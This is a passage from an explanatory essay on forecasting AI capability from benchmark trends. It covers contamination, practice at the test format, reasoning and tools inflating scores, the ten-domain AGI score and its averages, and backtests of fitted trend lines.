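The one-time doubling and the feedback loop look the same after one year, which is roughly where things stood after METR's report. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that 2027 would bring about two years' worth of progress at the old pace if the speed-up was a one-time doubling, and four to five years' worth if it was the start of a feedback loop. Globaia, which reports these figures, notes that METR's data fit both.

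Forethought, a research organisation, argues that a loop could continue even with a fixed supply of compute. The two main obstacles it identifies are that limited compute restricts how many experiments researchers can run in parallel, and that training each new generation of models can take months. It responds that better methods also let experiments and training runs use less compute and finish sooner. METR saw no major bottleneck in compute, data or methods over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

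## What besides knowledge can raise a score?

All these projections start from measured scores, which can rise without better knowledge. A system may have seen the questions during training, practised the test's format, reasoned for longer or searched the web. Each of these distorts the estimated yearly rate of improvement only if its effect changes between the earlier score and the later one.

If a distortion adds *b*₁ points to the earlier score and *b*₂ points to the later one, then

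measured rate = true rate + (*b*₂ − *b*₁) / *T*

Suppose leaked questions add 1 point to one score and 4 points to a score from two years later. The measured rate of improvement is then 1.5 points a year too high. If leaked questions had added 4 points to both scores, the measured rate would be correct even though both scores were too high.

A distortion can also shrink as systems improve, which makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose every system has memorised the answers to the same 10% of the questions. A system that would otherwise score 50% then scores 55%, and one that would score 90% scores 91%. The measured gain is 36 points instead of 40, because the better system would have answered most of the leaked questions correctly anyway. The error rate falls by 80% with or without the leak (from 45% to 9%, or from 50% to 10%), so whether a bias cancels out depends on whether progress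 is measured in points gained or as the percentage fall in errors.

### Leaked questions

The web text in a model's training data can include benchmark questions with their answers. A model that has seen a question often enough may repeat the answer without knowing much about the subject. Researchers call this contamination, and Sarma and colleagues note evidence of it across widely used tests. Contamination probably adds more to later scores than to earlier ones, because copies of a test spread after its release. GPT-3 can't have trained on MMLU, which came out four months later, but it may have seen some of the practice exams that MMLU's questions came from.

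One way to measure contamination is to compare scores on published questions with scores on similar questions that the makers kept private. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis published 600 of the 6,000 short factual questions in its AA-Omniscience test and kept the rest private (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones in October 2026, on a scale from −100 to 100. Almost a year of exposure therefore seems to have made little difference.

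This is encouraging but limited evidence. A few of the 86 models could have memorised the public questions without noticeably changing the average. Artificial Analysis had also just removed questions that had become too easy, some of which may have leaked. A small set of questions from late 2025 has also had much less time to spread than MMLU.

Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that get new questions every month or that only a few people can see. New questions can't have leaked, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones, which would create another bias that changes over time.

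### Practice at the test's format

A model can also raise its score by practising the kind of task a test uses, without seeing any of the test's questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) measured this effect on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. It compared 56 base models, which are models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers divided older models from newer ones at November 2023, because around then developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer data to the main training text.

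At the same training compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra practice before testing it again. For MMLU, this was around 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap disappeared on both tests.

The older models could have learned facts as well as the format from the practice questions, so this result alone does not show that the format was responsible. A second experiment used the "cloze" version of MMLU, in which a model is given only the question, without the lettered options, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant lead on this version, even without the extra practice. Their advantage apparently came from being better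 at answering multiple-choice questions, not from having more knowledge for the same amount of compute.

The researchers also tried the reverse with ARC and HellaSwag, two tests that normally use the cloze format. Newer models had no lead in that format, but they had a large lead when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format. If newer models had simply memorised the answers, one would expect them to lead in both formats.

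Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that, for a given amount of compute, the apparent progress in scores since November 2023 shrinks to one-sixth after the adjustment. This five-sixths reduction is not the share of yearly MMLU gains that came from practice. Frontier scores also rise because developers use more compute, which this comparison deliberately excludes, and the largest models in the study had only 70 billion parameters.

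The extra practice removed the gap between older and newer models on GPQA, but only 19% of it on MMLU-Pro, where the newer models' remaining lead was statistically significant. When the researchers cut the MMLU-Pro questions from ten options to four, the remaining lead was smaller and no longer significant, so the practice questions may not have prepared models well for the ten-option format.

How much these practices affect a yearly rate depends on when developers adopted them. If 7 of the 42.5 points between GPT-3 and GPT-4 on MMLU came from practice with the test format, the rate without them would be 12.5 points a year instead of 15.0. The 7 points come from a comparison of much smaller models, so this is only an illustration. Once all leading developers prepare their models this way, the effect should be roughly constant and should distort rates between later models much less.

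Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider such practice cheating. They compare it to training at high altitude, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban it, and it became a normal way to prepare. The researchers recommend giving all models the same practice before comparing them.

### Recalling a fact and working out an answer

A system can answer some questions only from memory. Without web access, it either has some record of who won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 or has to guess. Other questions, including many of the physics questions in GPQA, require combining facts or doing a calculation, so a system can raise its GPQA score by reasoning better, even if it has learned no new physics.

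Multiple-choice tests also make recall easier, because the right answer is among the options. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked which facts a model could retrieve in different question formats during training. When the model could already retrieve a fact in another format, it could also do so by the expected point in training in 72% of cases for multiple-choice questions, 50% for open questions, and 32% for sentence completion.

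Reasoning models complicate the distinction, because reasoning can help a model remember. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to where the fact appears, then had it either continue the text or answer a question about the fact. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig there?).

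GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning. Across the study, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. These ranges suggest that turning on reasoning could raise a frontier model's score on such facts by roughly 10 to 20 points without changing what it has stored. The result may not extend to more obscure facts, since these came from Wikipedia, which most developers train on.

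Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning raises scores on knowledge questions, using models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified involve a single step, so there is little to work out. Reasoning still helped, and the researchers found no sign that it helped more on complex questions than on simple ones.

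Part of the gain from reasoning came from extra computation alone. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the repeated sentence. Most of the rest of the gain seems to come from related facts that the model writes down, which make the right answer easier to find. When the model invented some of these facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

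Reasoning helps much less when a model has not stored the facts. On *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a test of short factual questions in Korean, reasoning raised the share of correct answers by 2.5 points for Qwen3-8B, which still got only 7.8% right. It lowered the share by 1.1 points for a Korean model, EXAONE 4.0-32B.

A rate calculated from a pre-2024 model and a recent reasoning model therefore includes both growth in knowledge and better access to that knowledge. This is probably part of the reason reasoning models show a faster trend. The problem is smaller when comparing two recent models, because both reason at length and slightly more reasoning barely raises the score. On AA-Omniscience, for example, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 got 57% right at its highest reasoning setting and 56% at the next one down.

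### Tools, prompts and repeated attempts

Web search raises scores on factual questions much more than reasoning does. If a chart of SimpleQA Verified scores switched from testing without tools to testing with search, it would show a gain of over 40 points even for the same model. Search can also lead a system to a published copy of the question and its answer, and the resulting gain is little evidence of how well the system researches an unfamiliar topic.

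Tools affect each benchmark differently. A calculator or a program helps with mathematics questions, which HLE includes, but not with naming an award winner. A constant correction for tools would therefore be unreliable. Keeping two series, one with tools and one without, is safer.

Prompts usually matter less, but they can still change an MMLU score by 4 or 5 points. Scores can also change when a different language model marks the same answers, as in a study Costa cites. Replacing an old marking model with a newer one can therefore create an apparent yearly gain or hide a real one.

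Repeated attempts can also raise a score. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of three independent attempts is right about 65% of the time. A more generous method counts a question as solved if any attempt is right. Gekhman and colleagues used this method with up to 100 attempts to find out what a model can recall. These scores should not appear in the same series as ordinary accuracy, because a user would not know which of the 100 answers to trust.

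### Which results developers publish

Developers choose which benchmarks to report when they release a model. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published on 52 benchmarks. They found that developers tend to report a benchmark less often, or drop it, once their models do well on it. The three companies also report different sets of benchmarks, and each company changes its set from one model to the next. Of the 25 benchmarks on which no model had reached 80%, 23 had come out in 2024 or 2025.

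The choice of which benchmarks to report can bias an estimated rate of improvement in either direction. Dropping benchmarks where scores have little room left to rise makes the average gain in an announcement look large, but progress seems to have stopped on the dropped benchmarks.

Developers might also leave out a test because the result was disappointing. Suppose a company runs ten tests, each with a random error of about 3 points, and publishes the five with the most favourable errors. Its published scores will be about 2 points too high on average. If it does this for every model, most of the bias cancels out when its models are compared, but if an independent tester measured the earlier score, the full 2 points count as progress.

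Independent testing helps, but much of it may come from a single source. In Costa's sample of 71 quantitative results on AI progress, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme, so a mistake in that programme's method could affect most of these results.

### Has stored knowledge risen as fast as multiple-choice scores?

Short-answer tests without tools are the best available check on whether systems have more facts to draw on. AA-Omniscience covers 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and includes a penalty for guessing. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and a partly correct answer or a refusal earns nothing. The net score is

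100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not get right, or about 49% of all questions, so its net score was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but had the best net score, 4.8, because it declined to answer more often.

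| Date | Best accuracy | Best net score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, launch | 39% (Grok 4, GPT-5) | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) |
| Spring 2026 | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| September 2026 | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| October 2026, version 1.1 | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

The last row belongs to a different series because version 1.1 left out questions that had become too easy. Most models therefore score lower on that version.

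Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the best accuracy rose by 28 points in about 14 months, or 24 points a year. The odds of a correct answer multiplied by about 2.7 a year. Over the same period, the top score on GPQA Diamond rose from 87.7% to 96%, or about 7 points a year, and the odds multiplied by about 2.9 a year. Measured by odds, factual recall has improved about as fast as multiple-choice scores. But the GPQA figure is unreliable so close to the ceiling, and both GPQA scores came from OpenAI.

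More guessing doesn't explain the gain in accuracy. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43. The difference between them means that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, half as many as GPT-5.

Much of the gain, however, came from one model. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro beat Grok 4's accuracy by 14 points soon after the benchmark's launch, and Artificial Analysis later listed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at 56%. From Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5.1, accuracy rose about 14 points a year. The benchmark's makers had filtered the questions to be hard for models available before the launch, which may have made the first jump, to Gemini 3 Pro, larger.

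When reasoning models were new, recall seems to have improved more slowly than scores on GPQA Diamond. The SimpleQA F-score rose by only about 10 points from o1-preview, released in September 2024, to Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, while the top GPQA Diamond score rose by 49 points during 2024. The periods overlap only partly and the scoring rules differ, but the gap fits the idea that reasoning helped more on GPQA than on plain recall.

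The cause of the later gains on AA-Omniscience is less clear. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with public weights, larger ones were more accurate, so recent models may store more facts. But the leading models also reason before they answer, which helps them recall facts they already store. Separating the two causes would require running old and new models with reasoning switched off.

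HLE-Diamond, a new version of HLE, may help separate recall from reasoning. Artificial Analysis describes it as a revised set of 1,000 questions, half testing knowledge and half testing reasoning. Analysts could test the same systems on both halves under the same conditions and calculate a yearly rate of improvement for each half.

### Which rate to use

Whether to include gains from reasoning and search depends on what the rate is for. Someone who uses an AI system to get correct answers may not care whether it remembered them, worked them out or looked them up. For that person, these gains make the system more useful, which is a good reason to measure systems the way people use them. But a rate measured with search doesn't show how fast models themselves are learning facts.

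| Question | Conditions for both scores |
|---|---|
| How fast is directly accessible knowledge growing? | No tools, reasoning off, short answers |
| How fast is a model improving at answering on its own? | No tools, reasoning on |
| How fast are the answers that users get improving? | The tools and settings that users have |
| How fast are training methods improving? | Equal training compute and equal practice at the format |

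Stored knowledge still matters for systems that can search. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model needs to understand a question's context and acronyms to search efficiently, and that a knowledgeable model can avoid some slow, expensive searches. A model also has to recognise when it doesn't know something, or it may not search at all.

When models are tested with tools, the measured rate of improvement also depends on the tools. If a search engine gets better or more of the relevant documents go online, scores can rise even though the model is the same.

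## Why does uneven ability limit forecasts over several years?

Even a carefully measured rate of improvement on knowledge questions covers only one kind of ability. To forecast AI progress more broadly, analysts usually average scores from many areas and extend the trend. This forecast can be wrong because an average can rise steadily while its parts don't. Suppose a system climbs from 0% to 100% in one subject during the first year, then does the same in another subject during the second. Its average across the two rises by 50 points each year, although neither subject improved steadily. With more subjects, the average keeps rising only as long as the system starts improving in new subjects after it reaches 100% in others.

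### A score made of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which underlies most major IQ tests. Each domain counts for 10% of the score, so a system that matches the adult in all ten scores 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

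Hendrycks and colleagues described tasks, gave examples, and in some cases set pass marks on existing tests, rather than writing a new set of questions. For instance, a system earns both points for common sense if it scores more than 85% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and more than 80% on a test of moral common sense. It earns both points for science if it gets the top mark in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology) on Advanced Placement exams, which American school students take for university credit. People can grade by hand, and the researchers accept that different graders may reach different totals.

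Pass marks make the domain scores move in steps. A system can improve a great deal without reaching the next mark, and improving further after passing adds no points. In general knowledge, for example, GPT-4 already had full marks for common sense, science, social science and history, so GPT-5 could gain only in culture, where it scored one of the two points. Culture covers current affairs, which graders test with web search switched on, and popular culture, which they test partly with images and music. The extra point may have come from better tools or perception rather than more stored facts. Meanwhile, the top score on GPQA Diamond rose by 49 points in 2024 alone.

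### Projecting the total and its parts

The AI Frontiers article *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, which discusses the same framework, describes GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. The score rose 30 points in the 2.4 years between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, or 12.5 points a year. If it kept rising at that rate, the remaining 43 points would take 3.4 years, and the score would reach 100% around January 2029.

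The last column of the table makes the same calculation for each domain separately.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Change | Full marks at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 | early 2028 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 | already reached |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 | already reached |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | +7 | August 2026 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 | late 2032 |
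| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 | never |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | +4 | early 2029 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | +6 | early 2027 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 | never |
| *Total* | *27* | *57* | *+30* | *January 2029* |

Reading, writing and mathematics contributed 10 of the 30 points gained and cannot add any more. Without them, the same progress adds only 8.3 points a year. The three domains that did not improve account for 23 of the 43 missing points. If their scores stay the same, the total cannot exceed 77%, and it would take until late 2032 to reach that level.

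The two methods give similar answers at first and very different ones later:

| Time after GPT-5 | Straight line through the total | Sum of the ten domain projections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 70% | 65% |
| 2 years | 82% | 70% |
| 3 years | 95% | 73% |

A difference of 4 or 5 points after one year is small for a score that people assign partly by judgement, but it grows to 22 points after three years. For the straight-line forecast to be right, the stalled domains would have to start improving soon, and quickly enough to replace the gains from domains that have reached the maximum score.

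A total of 100% is also a much stricter target than a high average, because a system reaches it only when its slowest domain is full. If each of the ten domains independently had a 90% chance of being full by a certain date, the chance that all ten would be full by then would be only about 35%.

Scores for newer models would help to settle which projection is better, but there seem to be no published ten-domain scores for any model later than GPT-5. The definition's official website, the Center for AI Safety's *A Definition of AGI*, gives scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5. For October 2026, the straight line predicts about 72% and the domain projections about 66%, so a new assessment would have to be quite precise to tell them apart.

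Other tests suggest that at least one stalled domain may have begun to improve. In memory retrieval, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored none of the four points for avoiding invented facts. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 later gave about half as many wrong answers as GPT-5. A grader might now award some of those points, although fewer mistakes on one test may not be enough.

### Averages that punish weak domains

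The 57% is an arithmetic mean of the domain scores, so a strong domain can make up for a weak one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can therefore be misleading. A system that scored 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, which would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing each domain's score alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps a single number but changes how to average. The method uses the generalised mean of the *n* domain scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ:

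*M*ₚ = [(*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. Lower values of *p* give more weight to the weakest scores. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. With *p* = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean. For a system that scores 90% in one domain and 10% in another, these three means are 50%, 30% and 18%. To avoid choosing one value of *p*, Fourati averages the results over all values from −1 to 1.

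| Averaging rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over *p* from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

(Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is one point higher than the figure in the current version of *A Definition of AGI*.)

The combined score in the last row rose by about 7 points a year. A straight line through it reaches 100% in 2036, more than seven years later than the line through the arithmetic mean. Both lines are based on the same domain scores from the same two models.

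The later date is no more trustworthy, because the stricter means depend heavily on how they treat a zero. A true geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With GPT-5's current domain scores, replacing the zero for memory with one millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of 15%, and replacing it with 1% of full marks gives 39%, although no memory test could distinguish between those two replacement scores.

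The combined score can also jump. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its arithmetic mean would be 3 points higher, but by the formula above, its combined score would be about 54%, more than twice GPT-5's. A trend line fitted to this score before the jump would be too low, and one fitted just after it would be much too steep.

Fourati argues that the combined score is more realistic because it is close to results on difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5's combined score is 24%, and its Pro version scored 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. GPT-4's combined score is 7%, and it scored 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak support, because a benchmark score depends on how hard its makers chose to make the questions. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.1's 88% on GPQA Diamond would suggest that the combined score is too low.

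How much each ability should count in the average depends on the task. A sense of rhythm, one of the abilities in the auditory domain, matters little for answering legal questions. But an assistant that works on a project for months needs to remember what happened last week, and no amount of mathematical skill would make up for forgetting it.

### Can one number describe a system?

Averages would be less of a problem if all abilities rose and fell together. Krakauer tested whether they do by applying principal component analysis to the benchmark scores described earlier. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. If one such sum captures nearly all the variation, its value for a given model is enough to estimate that model's score on each test.

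The first component accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval. All five tests had almost the same weight in it. In studies of human intelligence, the corresponding figure is typically 40% to 60%.

This agreement is partly due to newer models being better at everything. Krakauer removed that effect by fitting a line to each test's scores over time and analysing only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component still accounted for 77%, so models that score above the line on one of these tests tend to do so on the others too.

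Krakauer then split the models by release date and repeated the original analysis on four of the tests, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Share of variation captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer reads the first component's fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, but calls the evidence for a second component only suggestive. Even "suggestive" may be too strong, because the last period has only four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models at random, the first component reached 64% in about one case in twenty. With four models, this would happen more often. The 64% is therefore compatible with a strong common factor, a weak one or none.

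Saturation may also have contributed to the fall. By late 2024, leading models scored close to the ceiling on most of the four tests. The differences between their scores were small enough for noise and faulty questions to matter, which would make the tests look less related even if the models were no more specialised than before.

After Krakauer removed the first component from the five-test data, most pairs of tests were negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. A model that is better than its general level on some tests must be worse than that level on others, and with five equally weighted tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. Krakauer's interpretation that models gain one skill at the expense of another therefore needs caution. The pairs that stayed positively correlated, MATH with GPQA Diamond and GSM8K with HumanEval, are more informative. They suggest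 that hard reasoning problems and more routine step-by-step work are partly separate skills.

A more basic limit for forecasters is that such an analysis measures how models differ, so it can't detect an ability they all lack. If every model scores zero on memory storage, including that test adds no variation. The first component could therefore explain 90% of the variance even if one domain never improved.

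### Differences between developers

The linked capability scale of Ho and colleagues also gives each system a single number. To see how much information this loses, they used the number to predict each system's scores on individual benchmarks. The predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25.

The errors followed a pattern by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, the prediction was too low for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on programming and Google more on images.

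They also cite a 2025 analysis by Greg Burnham, published by Epoch AI, that found two main components in almost the same data. One was close to their general capability score. Burnham named the other "Claudiness" because it combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

Two models with similar averages can therefore have very different knowledge scores. Fourati reproduces results on 17 benchmarks from an evaluation report by Google, which include this pair:

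| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 benchmarks | 56.5% | 55.2% |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 29.3% | 54.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 77.2% | 59.6% |

The averages differ by about one point, while the recall scores differ by 25. A correct forecast of the next record on a capability index could therefore still lead to a poor forecast for SimpleQA Verified. If the next record-holder comes from a developer that puts less effort into factual recall, the index can rise even though the new leader scores lower on recall than the previous one. Forecasting the frontier score on each benchmark separately avoids this problem, because that score is the best result from any developer on that test.

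### Can weak domains catch up quickly?

One objection to the domain projections is that flat scores can start to rise. Developers may have put little work into a weak domain, and its scores could rise quickly once they put in more.

The change from GPT-4 to GPT-5 largely supports this. GPT-4 scored zero in reasoning, visual processing, auditory processing and memory storage. GPT-5 improved on three of these four by a combined 17 points, more than half of its total gain. Anyone who assumed in 2023 that the zeros would remain would have missed most of the improvement.

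A more recent example comes from ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of how well a model navigates a computer screen. In the results that Fourati reproduces, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11.4% and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 72.7%. This test accounted for over a fifth of the successor's total gain across the 17 benchmarks. The gain was 16 points on HLE and under 6 on GPQA Diamond.

Quick gains in a weak domain often stop well short of full marks. In auditory processing, GPT-5 earned all four points for recognising speech and two of three for its own voice, but none for rhythm, judging music or telling similar speech sounds apart. In visual processing, it earned points for perceiving and generating images but none for spatial reasoning. Developers could probably gain the early points faster because speech recognition and image generation already existed as separate systems.

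Memory storage may be harder to improve because there are fewer existing methods to build on. The tasks include recalling what the user discussed with someone yesterday, or the main conflict in a film shown last weekend. Developers work around the problem by giving the model very long inputs or letting it search saved documents. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and don't scale to tasks that build up weeks of context. They suggest that a real solution might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model gains experience.

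A product that saves notes from earlier conversations might already pass some of these tasks. The next memory score may therefore depend partly on whether graders accept such aids, and a jump from 0 to 3 could come more from a new product feature than from a change in the model.

Progress in one domain can also hold back another. GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer when it reasons at length, and it gained nothing in the speed domain. Longer reasoning makes quick reactions harder unless computation becomes much faster.

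Three of the four domains that scored zero began to improve within 2.4 years, so it is reasonable to expect memory storage to improve too, but four cases are too few for a reliable probability. The forecast depends mainly on when the improvement starts. If memory storage began to rise in August 2027 at the rate that reasoning did, 2.9 points a year, it would reach the maximum score in early 2031. Each year of delay would make that date a year later, and a record of zeros can't be used to predict when the rise will start.

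## How accurately have fitted trends predicted later scores?

On individual benchmarks where scores were already rising, the best curve-fitting methods have typically missed later scores by around 8 to 10 percentage points. Almost all of the forecasts tested were for a year ahead or less.

### How a backtest works

In a backtest, the analyst picks a past cutoff date, fits a curve only to earlier scores, and compares the curve's predictions with later scores. The analyst then moves the cutoff forward and repeats the process. This is called an expanding window because the fitting data always start at the same date and grow with each step.

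The usual summary of the errors *e*₁ to *e*ₙ is the root mean square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √[(*e*₁² + … + *e*ₙ²) / *n*]

The four MMLU scores used earlier to fit a line in log-odds are enough for a very small backtest.

| Scores used for the fit | Model predicted | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 93.8% | 88.7% | 5.1 points |
| GPT-3, GPT-4 | o1 | 95.9% | 91.8% | 4.1 points |
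| GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o | o1 | 93.2% | 91.8% | 1.4 points |

The RMSE is just under 4 points, slightly higher than the average error of 3.5 because squaring gives large misses more weight.

The example also shows that a line can fit past scores well and still forecast poorly. The first line passes exactly through the scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 but misses the next score by 5 points. A line fitted to all four scores misses GPT-4o and o1 by only about 1 point each, but this doesn't show that it forecasts well, because those two scores were used to fit it. When a curve has more parameters, a close fit is even weaker evidence of a good forecast.

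On these four MMLU scores, the fitted line was no more accurate than simply predicting that the latest score would not change. Both forecasts had an RMSE of just under 4 points.

Backtests can make a forecasting method look more accurate than it is, because the analyst already knows the later scores. Someone who tries ten curves and reports the best one has partly used those scores to choose the curve. The safest remedy is to publish the forecasting formula before the new scores exist.

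### Extrapolating from compute

Some early forecasts used training compute, or something closely related to it, instead of time. Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) started from eight versions of GPT-3 that differed in size. OpenAI had trained all eight on the same amount of text, which was more than was efficient for the small ones. A plot of scores against size would therefore have understated how much scores rise with size when developers train each model efficiently. Finnveden instead used each version's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of unseen text, and used published scaling laws to convert loss into compute.

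The forecast covered 11 task categories, including translation and factual questions. Finnveden rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as 0 and an estimated maximum as 1, then fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves against the logarithm of the loss. Most categories improved at similar rates, but in arithmetic and word unscrambling, the smaller versions made almost no progress and the largest ones improved very quickly.

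These exceptions also affected the average. In a plain average over all benchmarks, progress seemed to speed up sharply for the largest versions of GPT-3. Much of this came from arithmetic, which had ten benchmarks while the typical category had four or five. When Finnveden gave each category equal weight, the acceleration was much smaller.

The first test was Finnveden's *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), which compared the scores of Google's PaLM model with S-shaped curves fitted only to GPT-3. PaLM's average was right on the trend, but it did better than predicted on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and worse on factual questions, sentence completion and working out what a pronoun refers to. The factual questions are the closest of these to a knowledge benchmark, so a forecaster interested in knowledge would have been too optimistic.

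Finnveden repeated the comparison in 2023 with GPT-4, fitting new curves to the scores of both GPT-3 and PaLM. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 beat the trend on school science questions, fell below it on two others and matched it on the fourth. Its average was again on trend, though an average of four nearly saturated tests is weak evidence. Finnveden judged the match from graphs, so these results have no RMSE to compare with later work.

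Both comparisons treated the new model's compute as known or estimated it after release. Compute can be hard to estimate even then. Leaked figures for PaLM 2 were consistent with two estimates of its effective compute that differed by a factor of more than three, and its scores fitted the trend about equally well with either. A forecast for a particular year must also predict how much compute developers will use by then, which is another source of error.

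David Owen studied the same question in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), fitting S-shaped curves to the scores of several developers' models on BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of language-model tests. Developers often train a small model on more text than is efficient, because small models are cheaper to run, so Owen replaced each model's compute figure with the least compute that would have reached the same loss. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Owen could predict average performance over many tasks but not performance on individual tasks.

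Average scores are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks because errors on different tasks partly cancel out. If forecasts for 20 tasks each miss by about 15 points, and the errors are independent, the forecast for the average misses by about 15/√20, or 3.4 points. Errors that all tasks share don't cancel, so a new training method that raised every score would make the forecast for the average as wrong as the forecasts for the individual tasks.

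### Predicting one test from others

Single tasks become more predictable when the forecaster knows how a model did on other tests. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores for 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes trained in similar ways. The scores came from MMLU and other standard tests of common sense, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. The researchers reduced each model's scores to three principal components, which together captured about 97% of the variation. They then fitted an S-shaped curve:

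error rate = *h* × σ(*β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃ + *α*)

*S*₁ to *S*₃ are the model's values on the three components, and σ is the logistic function used earlier to link benchmarks. The fit determines the weights *β*, the constant *α* and the scale *h*, which the researchers restricted to between 0.8 and 1.

To test the method, the researchers fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. The targets included four BIG-Bench tasks, among them three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, on which other researchers had reported sudden, supposedly unpredictable jumps. The predictions were accurate on these tasks. Using training compute as the input instead gave a much higher mean squared error.

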